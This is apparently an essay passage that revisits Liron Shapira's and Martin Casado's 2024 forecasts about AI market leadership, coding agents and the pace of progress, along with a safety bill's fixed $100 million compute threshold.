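On 21 May 2026 Shapira re-released his 2024 episode on Casado. He wrote that enough time had passed to revisit his claims from that year, and added, "I claim they've been aging well!" He did not say which claims he meant or compare them with later events. The rest of the new notes follow those that Doom Debates published in July 2024, including the statement that existing AIs "are getting close to surpassing human-level general intelligence".

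Casado's side is easier to judge, because Labenz had pressed him for forecasts on The Cognitive Revolution. Casado offered to bet a dollar that in two years no company would be a clear leader with 80% of the market for large models. He would have won, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling leading models by 2026. He had reasoned, sensibly, that each improvement costs the leader more, while the followers can learn from the leader's models.

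Casado's predictions about agents were less accurate. Labenz asked him whether an assistant in 2027 would be able to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. Casado guessed that agents would get "80% there", fail on the unusual cases, and become useful mainly because people redesigned websites around them. He had seen no sign of a general knowledge worker in the companies he studied. Less than two years later, Shapira was giving his agents one-sentence requests and getting back a page-long plan, then 500 lines of working code, within minutes. He would once have given a senior engineer two days to do the same jobs. The agents worked from the same documentation people use and drafted most of their own instructions.

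Casado has a partial defense, because he had said that AI would do very well in areas with firm rules. Code is such an area, since a computer can quickly check whether a program runs. Shapira said in March that robotics was "still pretty primitive" and that people like him might retreat to work that touches the physical world. But the agents were also making his video thumbnails, which had taken people about five hours and now needed about a minute of human attention. Casado's expectation of no "step change" looks wrong for desk work, and Shapira was much closer on the pace of progress.

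Even if Shapira is right about the pace of AI progress, he could be wrong about the bill. Fast progress makes safety tests more urgent, but it also means that any delay caused by the bill would have done more harm. It also exposes a flaw in the bill's design, since the fixed $100 million threshold would have exempted increasingly capable models as costs fell. Newsom made a similar objection. Better coding agents also don't show whether written protocols and tests make AI safer.

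No reply from Casado to the re-release is known. In December 2024, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado wanted to step back from the debate. Four days later, Casado (2024) called in *a16z partner Martin Casado* for AI policy based on evidence and not on "existential angst". The evidence since then has mostly supported Shapira's view of what AI can do, but in March 2026 Shapira himself judged that people could still keep control of it.
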